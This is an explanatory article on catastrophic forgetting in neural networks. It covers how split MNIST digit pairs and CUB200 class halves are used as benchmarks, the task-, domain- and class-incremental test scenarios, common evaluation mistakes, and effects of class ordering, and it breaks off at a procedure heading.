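# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks trained in sequence on MNIST digit pairs and CUB200 class halves

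## What catastrophic forgetting is

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp fall in a neural network's accuracy on earlier material after training on later material. For example, if a network learns to tell 0 from 1 using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and is then trained on images of 2 and 3, it will almost certainly label a 0 as 2 or 3. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022), a network trained on two pairs in turn put every image of all four digits into class 2 or class 3, even though the researchers had inserted a phase between the two rounds of training that was meant to protect the first pair. When they trained a network on all five pairs of digits in turn without such a phase, it ended at 19.49% accuracy over the ten digits, about what a network scores if it gets the last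 two digits right and the other eight wrong. The same network reached 98.02% when they trained it on all ten digits at once.

A group of classes that the network trains on together is a task. Here 0/1 is one task and 2/3 is the next.

### The network and its loss

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers. It turns them into ten scores, one per digit, through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The layers between the pixels and the scores are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. Most hidden units then apply a rule called ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Without a rule like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

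*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses a typical network for these experiments, with two hidden layers of 400 ReLU units each and roughly 478,000 weights. The 4,000 weights in the output layer each affect the score of only one digit, while all the others affect the scores of every digit.

The last layer has one output unit per class. The raw score of an output unit is its logit, written $z$. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

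$$p_o = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $p_o$ is the probability of class $o$, and the sum runs over all the classes. The cross-entropy loss then measures how bad the answer was. If the right class is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

It is near zero when the network gives the right class a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

The example below uses an image of a 0 and a network with only three classes. The numbers are invented, but a real network does the same arithmetic.

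| Class | Logit, at first | Probability | Logit, later | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.090 | 4 | 0.844 |

At first the network correctly predicts 0, and the loss is $-\ln 0.665 = 0.41$. Later it predicts 2, and the loss is 2.17, although the logit for class 0 has not changed. Softmax compares the logits of all classes, so a rise in another class's logit is enough to make a correct prediction wrong.

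Training means changing the weights to bring the loss down. Gradient descent works out, for each weight $w$, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased a little, and then moves the weight a small step in the downhill direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses the average loss over a small batch of images from the training set; van de Ven and colleagues used batches of 128. Accuracy is measured on a separate test set, which the network never trains on. It is the share of test images for which the correct class has the highest logit.

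### Shuffled and ordered data

A gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch without accounting for any other images. If the batch comes from a shuffled MNIST, it holds about thirteen images of each digit. A step that raised the logit for class 2 on every image would make the network misclassify the 0s in the batch, which would increase their loss, so the gradient would counteract it. In ordered training, the 0s are gone by the time the 2s arrive, so the network can raise the logits for 2 and 3 on every image without increasing its training loss.

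van de Ven and colleagues ran this comparison with the amount of training held equal. One network trained on the five pairs in turn, for 2,000 steps each. Another took the same 10,000 steps, but each batch was a mixture of all ten digits. Over 20 repetitions the first averaged 19.89% and the second 98.17%. So lack of room in the network cannot be the explanation, a point that van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, also make: a set of weights that handles all the digits exists, and ordered training moves away from it or never gets there.

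Training on tasks in sequence causes forgetting only if the tasks also compete for the same weights. Tadros and colleagues showed this by training a toy network with no hidden layer on four black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, two at a time. When the images shared fewer than 12 pixels, the network learned the second pair without forgetting the first. With more overlap, it labelled all four images as members of the second pair. The shared pixels had acquired strong positive weights to the new output units, and these outweighed the pixels unique to the old images.

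### The first demonstrations

Researchers knew in the 1980s that new training would disturb what a network had already learned. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the disturbance would be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 using addition problems.

*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes McCloskey and Cohen's network, which had 28 input, 50 hidden and 24 output units. McCloskey and Cohen first trained it on the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no mistakes. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two and kept testing it on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after a second. The standard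 review of the early work, French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and 0% by the fifteenth. Yet a network of the same kind learned the addition table without trouble when the sums came in random order.

The word "catastrophic" comes from a comparison with people. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot them almost at once on a version of the same exercise. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of how people recognise items they have studied. He also found that further learning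 could make the models worse at telling studied items from new ones.

Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that this was a deep problem. They rebuilt the network and reproduced the collapse, from 16 correct sums out of 16 to 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five. But they objected that children don't learn arithmetic in separate blocks, with the ones never coming up again after the twos begin. They also retrained the network on the ones together with a new set of threes, and accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes. This recovery alone doesn't show that the ones had survived in the weights, because the network did about as well over those passes on the threes, which it had never seen. A real advantage for the ones appeared only over 25 passes, and it was much smaller than the jump to 97.5% suggests.

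### Stability and plasticity

French attributed catastrophic forgetting to shared weights. Every training example changes the same weights, which lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen but also lets new examples overwrite what it learned from old ones. Many of the 1990s remedies he reviewed made different inputs use different hidden units, which reduced forgetting but often made generalisation worse.

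Catastrophic forgetting reflects a tension that any learning system faces, which the literature calls the stability-plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is the capacity to change in response to new data, and stability is the capacity to keep what has already been learned. A network with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while ordinary training on one task after another is close to the opposite extreme. When Tadros and colleagues trained a network on 100 bird species from the CUB200 image collection and then on another 100, it finished with 5% accuracy on the first group and 95% on the second. Joint training on all 200 species gave 85% and 79%, respectively. The sequential network probably did better on the recent species because it almost never predicted the older ones, and so had fewer candidates to confuse. One of the protective methods in the same comparison had the opposite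 problem, with 71% accuracy on the old species and only 21.5% on the new ones.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the strictness of the trade-off between learning new data and retaining old data depends on whether the training objective contains any signal about the old data and whether the network has spare capacity. They trained small language models on a mix of English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on the earlier kind of text. A model with spare capacity improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had already trained on 17,000 words or word fragments per weight had no spare capacity, and whatever it gained in one language it lost in the other. An MNIST network that reaches 98% on shuffled data clearly has spare capacity, so its forgetting comes from the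 missing signal about old data.

### Why anyone trains in sequence

The obvious way to avoid forgetting is to keep the old data, mix it with the new, and train on everything. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) describe this as the usual workaround in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, but point out that with millions or billions of examples, adding a few bird species to a classifier means a long retraining run over all the species it could already recognise. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies often go further and retrain from scratch at intervals, because continued training on the combined data tends to give disappointing results. Sometimes the old data can't be reused. The text behind a large language model may be too big to handle again, or its owner may not release it. A device that has to learn on the spot from what its user does may have no room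 to store past data.

Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in newer architectures. Marek and colleagues trained a language model of two million weights on four exercises in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1000. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier exercises collapsed completely each time the model was trained on a new one. Larger models also forget, though less dramatically. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model BERT lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier language tasks when all its weights were free to change. Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, cut the loss to 0.6 points. However, it also lowered final average accuracy from 64.5% to 59.5%, another example of the stability-plasticity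 dilemma.

Some models forget little even when trained on tasks in sequence. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) covers large pre-trained models that take in images and instructions and output robot actions. These models learned one task after another through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, with little forgetting and no special protection against it. This required a combination of ingredients, including the large pre-trained model and reinforcement learning, and forgetting returned when any one was missing. A small network that starts from random weights and learns digits from labels has neither of those two, which is part of why the digit pairs remain a convenient test of forgetting. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, still used them to study how forgetting relates to a loss of variety in a network's internal features.

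A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether a network has lost the knowledge behind the right answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a language model two sets of facts about invented people, then trained it only on new facts whose answers resembled those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed early, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. A test at the low point before the recovery would have suggested that the model had lost facts that were still in its weights.

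## Splitting MNIST into five digit pairs

MNIST holds 70,000 images of single handwritten digits, with a standard division of 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers sort the images by label into five tasks and train the network on them in this order: 0/1, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and 8/9. Each task has about 12,000 training images and 2,000 test images, so one percentage point of accuracy on a task is about 20 test images.

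Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced the split in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), where they used it to test a way of protecting the weights that matter to earlier tasks. They gave each pair its own two output units and computed the loss over those two units only, because a loss over all ten digits would push down the logits of the digits missing from the current task. This setup deliberately removed one source of forgetting, and many later papers copied it.

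The grouping of digits is a convention. *Attention-Based Structural-Plasticity* (2019) pairs them at random, for example 0 with 5 and 1 with 6. Other papers use just two tasks, digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) took this version from a 2017 paper by Lee and colleagues. Two tasks are an easier test than five. When *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) compared several remedies for forgetting on the five pairs, two of them looked equally good after the second pair and differed only later.

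Permuted MNIST is an older, related benchmark. Every task contains all ten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a fixed way that differs from task to task. Farquhar and Gal object that a scrambled image looks like nothing the network has seen before, so it rarely causes the confident mistakes, such as taking a 1 for a 7, that make the digit pairs hard.

### One image, three tests

Two researchers can train the same network on the same five pairs and report very different results because they give it different information along with the image at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts the possibilities into three tests. The table shows each test applied to the same image, a handwritten 3, after the network has trained on all five pairs.

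| Test | Does the network receive the task? | What it must decide | Output units | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes: 2/3 | Is this a 2 or a 3? | Ten, in five pairs; only the units for 2 and 3 count | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | No | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | Two, which all five tasks share | 50% |
| Class-incremental | No | Which digit is this, from 0 to 9? | Ten, and all of them count | 10% |

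In the domain-incremental test, the right answer for a 3 is "second". With the usual pairs, the first digits are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the network is classifying digits as even or odd. If it confuses the 3 with a 5, it still gets the answer right, because both are second digits, but if it confuses the 3 with an 8, it gets the answer wrong. This test is harder than the task-incremental one, although both are two-way choices, because the same two output units have to serve all five pairs and the network was last trained to answer "first" for an 8, which looks a lot like a 3.

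In the class-incremental test, the network chooses among the digits it has trained on so far, so chance accuracy falls from 50% after the first pair to 25% after the second and 10% after the fifth.

The same trained network can classify the same image incorrectly in the class-incremental test and correctly in the task-incremental test. Suppose a network with ten output units has finished training, and for an image of a 3 it produces a logit of 1 for class 2, 3 for class 3, 5 for class 8, 4 for class 9, and 0 for the other six. The class-incremental test applies softmax to all ten classes. Class 8 gets a probability of 0.64 and class 3 gets 0.09, so the network answers 8. The task-incremental test applies softmax only to classes 2 and 3. Class 3 then gets 0.88, so the network answers 3.

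In their review, van de Ven and colleagues describe the class-incremental test as two problems in one: working out which task an image belongs to, and choosing between the digits of that task. For the network above, the probability of class 3 factors like this:

$$P(3) = P(\text{task } 2/3) \times P(3 \mid \text{task } 2/3) = 0.0984 \times 0.881 = 0.0867$$

The network can tell a 3 from a 2 quite well, but it gives the pair 2/3 a probability of only about 0.1. According to the review, identifying the task is often particularly difficult. In van de Ven and Tolias's experiments, ordinary sequential training averaged 87% on the task-incremental test, 59% on the domain-incremental test and 20% on the class-incremental test. A network that retained only the last pair and guessed on the other four would also score about 59% on the domain-incremental test.

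If the task is always known at test time, a simple way to avoid forgetting entirely is to train five small networks, one for each pair, and use the right one each time. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that preventing forgetting is not the real challenge in the task-incremental test. A method has to do better than the five separate networks, for instance by reusing what it learned from one pair so that the next needs fewer weights. Farquhar and Gal go further, saying that if the task is known, there is usually no need for a single network that learns in sequence.

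### Multi-headed and single-headed networks

Many papers describe this choice in older terms, based on heads, which are groups of output units. A multi-headed network has a separate head for each task, so something outside the network has to pick which head to read. A single-headed network uses the same head for all tasks. Researchers often use "multi-headed split MNIST" to mean the task-incremental test and "single-headed split MNIST" to mean the class-incremental one.

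Van de Ven and Tolias point out that the terms "multi-headed" and "single-headed" don't quite fit the three tests, because they describe the wiring of the output layer, while the tests differ in what information the network has. A single-headed network can still use the task's identity in its hidden layers. For example, context-dependent gating switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task, so it needs to know the task at test time however many heads the network has. "Single-headed" also covers both the domain-incremental test, where the network has two shared output units, and the class-incremental test, where it has ten, and these differ a great deal in difficulty.

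Papers also use the term "multi-headed" loosely. Farquhar and Gal found that some restrict only the predictions to the two digits of the current pair, while others, including that of Zenke and colleagues, also restrict the training loss. They mention a 2019 method by Hu and colleagues that has a single-headed set-up but, in Farquhar and Gal's judgement, effectively learns a different head for each task.

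### How a set-up goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to report a score without saying which test produced it. An average of 90% on the digit pairs would be very good in the class-incremental test but unimpressive in the task-incremental test, where a network with no protection against forgetting scores nearly as high. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* points out that researchers do not always realize the split can be used in more than one set-up.

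A recent paper, *The Art of Not Forgetting* (Atmuri and Bhogarajula, 2026), still lists the five pairs in the usual order without naming the test used on them. Atmuri and Bhogarajula score their model in bits per byte, which measures how well it predicts the next byte of data, and they warn readers not to compare the results with the accuracies in other papers. The missing test name matters little here because they report the digit experiment as a negative result.

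Zhu and Jin's set-up is more confusing. They say they use the task-incremental test and relabel the digits of each pair as 0 and 1, but they also describe a network with ten output units and a store of old examples labelled 0 to 9. If both descriptions hold, a stored 3 has the label 3 while a new 3 has the label 1. Their results don't make clear which test they used. The unprotected network seems to have ended at an average accuracy of about 40%, which is worse than guessing between two digits but twice what sequential training normally gets in the class-incremental test.

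Some of the confusion comes from similar names, and van de Ven and colleagues warn against mixing up "task-based" and "task-incremental". Training is task-based if the data arrive one task at a time with clear boundaries, as in the standard digit-pair split under all three tests. In "task-free" training, the mix of digits shifts gradually instead. "Task-incremental" describes what information the network has at test time. Saying that a network learned the pairs one by one therefore doesn't specify which test was used.

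Task identity can also leak in unintentionally through the output layer. Evaluation code often goes through the test images one task at a time. If it picks the higher of that task's two logits instead of the highest of all ten, it uses the task's identity to narrow the choice to two digits. The score is then task-incremental, even if the paper calls it something else.

Farquhar and Gal showed how much this matters. They trained networks with one output layer for all ten digits, as in the class-incremental test, but at test time masked every output except those of the correct pair. All the methods they compared did well. Without the mask, two methods that work by protecting old weights were right only on the most recent pair. In their example, a network trained on the first four pairs mistakes a 1 for a 7. The mask rules out 7 as an answer, so the mistake doesn't affect the score, even though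 the network would still make it in use.

A class-incremental test can still limit the choice to the digits that have appeared so far, since this doesn't reveal which of the earlier pairs an image came from. In *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), for example, the model chooses only among the classes it has already seen.

Farquhar and Gal accept that some applications justify separate outputs, but ask researchers who use them to say so "explicitly and prominently". They also set out five conditions for a good experiment. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confusion, all tasks should share their outputs, the network should not be told which task an example comes from at test time, it should not retrain freely on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. The class-incremental test on the digit pairs is the simplest experiment they know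 of that meets all five.

### Is MNIST too easy?

Serrà and colleagues doubt that MNIST is particularly challenging or representative of modern computer vision, and they ran their main experiments on a sequence of eight image datasets. Their objection has some merit, because easy data can distort a comparison in several ways.

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. It estimates how much each weight matters from the size of the gradients at the end of a task. Two digits are so easy to tell apart that these gradients are tiny, and so are the estimates. Van de Ven and Tolias had to set the penalty strength several orders of magnitude higher than usual before the method worked in the task-incremental test. Several earlier papers had searched a narrower range of settings and reported much worse results.

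MNIST digits are also easy to generate, which helps methods that train on generated examples of old digits. Van de Ven and Tolias leave open whether these methods would do as well on more complicated images.

The split can also fail to distinguish the methods a researcher wants to compare. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) compared networks that add hidden units during training with networks that remove them. In the class-incremental test on the digit pairs, every network's accuracy fell to near chance. When the networks could keep 50 old images per digit, they all did about equally well, with no consistent order. A gap between the two approaches appeared only on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes.

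Farquhar and Gal reply that the design of the experiment matters more than the difficulty of the images. They repeated their comparison on Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with pictures of clothing. In the class-incremental test, some methods scored lower but the ranking stayed the same. With separate outputs for each task, all the methods still looked similar, even on the harder images. They recommend the class-incremental version as a toy baseline and see a real risk that the field will adopt more complex datasets before it has fixed the design of its experiments.

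This is a good defence of the split as a minimum test. A method that can't keep ten digits apart is unlikely to do better with hundreds of classes of photographs, but success on the digits is weak evidence that it will work on harder images. Elastic weight consolidation shows that a failure only counts against a method if the researcher has tried a wide range of settings. Its failure in the class-incremental test does count, since van de Ven and Tolias searched just as widely there and it still scored 20%, no better than a network with no protection.

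### Which tests researchers chose in 2026

Researchers still use the split regularly, mostly as the easiest of several benchmarks, and often with the class-incremental test. Lillo and Cheney used that test, as did Cook, Sassatelli and colleagues (2026) in *Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation*. Cook and colleagues work with Hopfield networks, which produce an answer by settling into a stable state and may suit low-power analogue hardware. Each output unit in their model belongs permanently to one digit, and the model never receives the task, even during training. MNIST's ease helps them because basic Hopfield networks are known to be hard to train on anything more difficult. To use colour photographs, they first had to pass the images through a network that someone else had already trained.

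*Continual Learning without Continual Training* also uses a class-incremental test, but, unusually, its model's weights stay frozen throughout. The model stores five example images of each digit as the pairs arrive, 50 by the end, and uses them to classify new images. The researchers tested it on 200 images per digit, a fifth of the usual test set, so its scores have somewhat more sampling noise than most.

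*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports results on both the task-incremental and the class-incremental test, so readers can see whether a method is only good at telling apart the digits within a pair. The network in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) has a separate head for each pair, which makes the test task-incremental. Zhu and Jin also name the task-incremental test, with the ambiguities described above.

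None of these papers mentions a domain-incremental test on the digit pairs. For that kind of test, the researchers used other versions of MNIST. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* includes all ten digits in every task but rotates them by 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees, and *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* uses permuted MNIST. These versions are more natural choices because the network identifies the digit in every task and only the look of the images changes. On the digit pairs, the same test amounts to telling even digits from odd ones, a task few people need.

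## Splitting CUB200 into two halves

A method that prevents forgetting on the digit pairs may not work on realistic images and many more classes. Some researchers test this on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200 (CUB200), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Its creators wanted to study how computers tell apart things of the same general kind, such as two species of gull. According to the abstract of their first report, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, the popular image collections of the time were unsuitable for this because they covered only broad categories.

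### The dataset and its two versions

The first version of CUB200 dates from 2010. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 6,033 images for it, mostly of North American species, with 3,000 for training (15 per species) and 3,033 for testing. The 2011 version keeps the 200 species and roughly doubles the number of images, to 11,788. Papers often call both versions CUB-200, and the citation doesn't always show which one was used. For example, *FearNet* (Kemker and Kanan, 2017) cites the 2010 report but uses the 2011 images. The number of training images is a safer guide, since the 2011 version has about 30 per species.

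In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) took the species names from an online field guide, searched for each on Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to filter the results. Most species have 60 images of roughly 500 by 500 pixels. Each image also comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour, but experiments on forgetting normally use only the species label.

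Bird species are much harder to classify than digits. Wah and colleagues note that even expert bird watchers can barely distinguish some pairs of species, especially among the sparrows, and that two photographs of the same species can look very different if one bird is flying and the other is half hidden behind a branch. Their baseline classifier got 10.3% of the test images right from the full photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

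The 2011 version has a standard division into 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. Every species has 29 or 30 training images. Most have about as many test images, but Hugging Face's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* page puts the smallest test set for a species at 11. For this reason the customary score is mean-per-class accuracy, which averages over species instead of images. If there are $C$ species, and the network gets $r_c$ of the $n_c$ test images of species $c$ right, the score is

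$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{r_c}{n_c}$$

Suppose a network gets 27 out of 30 right for one species and 3 out of 11 for another. Its ordinary accuracy over the two is 30 out of 41, or 73%, while its mean-per-class accuracy is the average of 90% and 27%, or 59%. Over the whole dataset the two scores are usually close, because few species have such small test sets. On a group of 100 species, a network that completely forgets one species it used to classify perfectly loses exactly one percentage point of mean-per-class accuracy.

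### From photographs to 2,048 numbers

A network can learn MNIST directly from the 784 pixels of each image. A colour photograph of 500 by 500 pixels contains 750,000 numbers, so a first layer of 350 fully connected units would need more than 260 million weights. CUB200 has fewer than 6,000 training photographs, so such a network would almost certainly memorise them and do badly on new ones.

Researchers usually start with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They run each bird photograph through it once and keep the 2,048 numbers it computes just before its ImageNet predictions. Each number measures, roughly, how strongly one visual pattern appears in the photograph. Kemker and Kanan take these numbers from the mean pooling layer, which averages the strength of each pattern over all positions in the image.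 They then divide the numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares, which keeps the proportions between the patterns but removes their overall strength.

After this step, only a small classifier trains on the birds. Tadros and colleagues took its design from *FearNet*, with hidden layers of 350 and 300 units and 200 output units, for a total of 881,800 weights. The features account for much of the accuracy. When Kemker and colleagues trained a similar small network on all 200 species at once, it reached 62.1%, about six times the 2011 baseline.

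ResNet-50's weights stay frozen, so a photograph produces the same 2,048 numbers before and after the network trains on the second hundred species. Forgetting can happen only in the small classifier, whereas on the digit pairs it can happen in any layer. Kemker and colleagues chose this set-up to study forgetting rather than how networks learn visual features. Tadros and colleagues add that recent studies have found forgetting mostly in a network's later layers, and they compare the frozen layers to the primary visual cortex, which changes little after early development. If those studies are right, freezing the earlier layers hides little forgetting. The class-half split can't test this, though, and a good score on it is no evidence of how well a network would remember if it had to keep learning its visual features.

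Caltech's page for the dataset warns that some of the bird images are also in ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet may already have seen part of the test set. In the blog post *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, guopei compared checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, and found 23 identical pairs. An earlier list by the researcher Max Jaderberg had 22 overlaps among the 5,794 test images. guopei concluded that the effect on accuracy is negligible, and the arithmetic supports this. Even if the network got all 23 images right only because ResNet-50 had seen them, accuracy over the 200 species would be about 0.4 points too high.

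A checksum finds only exact copies, so it would miss a resized version of the same photograph. guopei links to a fuller list by Arun Mallya, who used perceptual hashing, which also catches images that look the same but differ in their pixel values. Duplicates are probably a smaller issue than ResNet-50's earlier training, which included other photographs of birds. Because of that training, no species in CUB200 is as new to the system as the digit 2 is to a network that has only seen 0 and 1.

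### Two ways to use the halves

*Biologically Inspired Sleep Algorithm for Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest protocol, with species 1 to 100 as the first task and species 101 to 200 as the second. The same group's 2022 paper also uses two tasks of 100 species, and trains the classifier for 50 passes through the data on each. The classifier must choose among all 200 species at the end, so this is a class-incremental test.

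Kemker and colleagues also begin with half of the species, which they call the base set, but then add the other hundred one at a time, in training sessions of about 30 images each. After each session, they measure accuracy on the base set, on the new species and on all species seen so far. This is also a class-incremental test, so they had to leave out PathNet, which builds a separate output layer for each session and needs to know which session a test image comes from.

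In the two-task version, the second task requires the network to learn to distinguish a hundred new species from each other. In the one-at-a-time version, every image in a session has the same label, so the network can bring its training loss close to zero by raising that label's logit on every input, without learning what the new bird looks like. In Kemker and colleagues' experiment, an unprotected network scored 100% on each new species right after training on it, probably just because it predicted the most recent label for every image.

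Kemker and Kanan follow the same protocol in *FearNet*, but also vary the size of the base set from 10 species to 150. Their system did better overall with a larger base set. They suggest this is because the network learns better internal features from more data, and fewer sessions remain to disturb them. A score from the one-at-a-time protocol therefore depends on the size of the base set, and using half the classes is only a convention.

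### How the halves differ from the digit pairs

The table compares the two-task bird protocol with the digit pairs. The weight counts are for the networks in Tadros and colleagues' 2022 paper.

| | Digit pairs | Class halves |
|---|---|---|
| Classes per task | 2 | 100 |
| Training images per class | about 6,000 | 29 or 30 |
| Training images per task | about 12,000 | about 3,000 |
| Test images per task | about 2,000 | about 2,900 |
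| Changes of task | 4 | 1 |
| Input to the trained network | 784 pixel values | 2,048 pre-trained features |
| Weights trained in sequence | about 2.4 million | about 880,000 |
| Average over tasks if only the last one survives intact | 20% | 50% |

The average in the last row can easily mislead. An average of 50% would be fairly good for an unprotected network on the digits, but on the bird halves it can mean that the network has completely forgotten the first hundred species. Tadros and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two halves separately.

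The shortage of images per class matters most for replay, which mixes old examples into new training. One of the methods in the 2022 paper keeps 0.75% of the old data. For a pair of digits, that is about 90 images, or 45 of each digit. For the first hundred bird species, the same percentage is about 22 photographs, so at least 78 species would have no stored example.

The class halves make only two tasks, so they also fail Farquhar and Gal's condition that there should be more than two. The one-at-a-time protocol meets this condition, with a hundred changes of task.

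The bird halves are a much better test than the digit pairs of whether a network can still distinguish the classes within an old task. A network that can identify only the task would get 1% of the birds right by guessing, but half of the digits.

### Related birds in the same half

The official numbering of the species runs mostly in alphabetical order by the name of the bird's group. The list, reproduced in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmfewshot.classification.datasets.cub*, part of an open-source image-recognition toolkit, starts with three albatrosses and ends with seven wrens and the Common Yellowthroat. Species with the same group name are therefore nearly always in the same half.

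The halves also differ in the size of their largest groups of related birds. The largest groups in the first half are eight gulls and seven flycatchers. The second half has 21 sparrows (numbers 113 to 133) and 25 warblers (158 to 182), which together make up almost half of its species. Wah and colleagues single out sparrows as hard to distinguish, so the second task is probably harder than the first even without forgetting. The joint training results fit this, with 85% on the first half and 79% on the second, though the list order may not be the only reason for the gap.

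Alphabetical order is only a rough guide to which birds look alike. The Brown Pelican (class 100) and the White Pelican (101) fall in different halves, as do the Eastern Towhee (21) and the Green-tailed Towhee (148). The crows are in the first half and the ravens are in the second.

The effect of this grouping on forgetting is hard to predict, because there are good arguments in both directions. A network that trains on similar birds in the same task learns to tell them apart. If the birds are in different tasks, the network never sees them together, and new training on one may overwrite what it learned about the other. The toy experiment with overlapping pixels suggests the same, as does Farquhar and Gal's view that confusable classes in different tasks make a test harder.

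Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come to the opposite conclusion in *The Lie of the Average*. They argue that the weights have to change more between consecutive tasks that are dissimilar, which causes more forgetting, so training is harder when similar classes share a task. They trained networks on six CIFAR-100 classes, split into three tasks of two, in all 90 possible arrangements. With one method, the best and worst arrangements differed by as much as 20%. For most of the methods they tried, accuracy rose with the similarity between tasks.

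*Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) compares three ways of arranging CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes: alphabetical, random, and grouped so that similar classes share a task. A network trained with Learning without Forgetting, which discourages changes to its old outputs, forgot significantly more with the grouped arrangement than with the other two. Alphabetical order separates similar classes in CIFAR-100, where "apple" and "pear" are far apart, but it puts similar birds together in CUB200. The numbered halves of CUB200 therefore resemble the grouped arrangement more than the alphabetical one. *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2025) also treats similar classes in one task as a problem. Its method sorts dissimilar classes into groups and trains a separate model on each group.

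*A continual learning survey* (2019), by contrast, found that task order made little difference. It compared several orderings of Tiny ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, including orders in which each new iNaturalist task was as related or as unrelated as possible to the earlier ones. The survey used a task-incremental test, which does not measure confusion between classes from different tasks, so its result may not carry over to the class-incremental test on the birds.

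### Testing the effect with random halves

To find out whether the numbered halves are unusual, a researcher can compare them with random halves. The researcher shuffles the 200 species with a recorded random seed, assigns the first hundred to one task and the rest to the other, and trains the same network in the same way. OpenMMLab's code already has an option to shuffle the species like this. A random division would put all 21 sparrows in the same half less than once in three million draws, so the sparrows and warblers would nearly always be spread over both tasks.

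One random division isn't enough, because there are about $9 \times 10^{58}$ ways to assign 100 of the 200 species to the first task. According to Lai, Zhou and colleagues, papers typically try three to five random orders, which greatly understates how much the results vary. If the numbered halves were no different from random ones, they would still come last one time in four when compared with three random divisions, but only one time in 20 when compared with 19.

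The comparison also needs to separate forgetting from task difficulty. A random division moves some of the sparrows into the first task, which would probably lower accuracy on that task even without forgetting. Each division therefore needs its own joint-training run as a reference. Training on the numbered halves in reverse order would also help, because it changes only which group of species comes last.

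An unprotected network is a poor choice for this test because it ends at about 5% on the first half, which leaves almost no room for an unfavourable division to make it worse. Any effect should be easier to see in a network with some protection, which retains part of the first task.

A researcher looking for the largest possible effect could also construct extreme splits. Lai, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing one arrangement with as much similarity between tasks as possible, one with as little as possible, and a random one. For the birds, one extreme would keep every family whole within a half, and the other would divide each family between the halves. Assigning every other species on the numbered list to the same half comes close to the second extreme, with 11 sparrow species in one half and 10 in the other.

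## Training in sequence and the two reference runs

One network trains on the tasks in sequence. A second network with the same architecture trains on all the data together, and its score is a rough estimate of how well the first could have done without forgetting.

### The procedure

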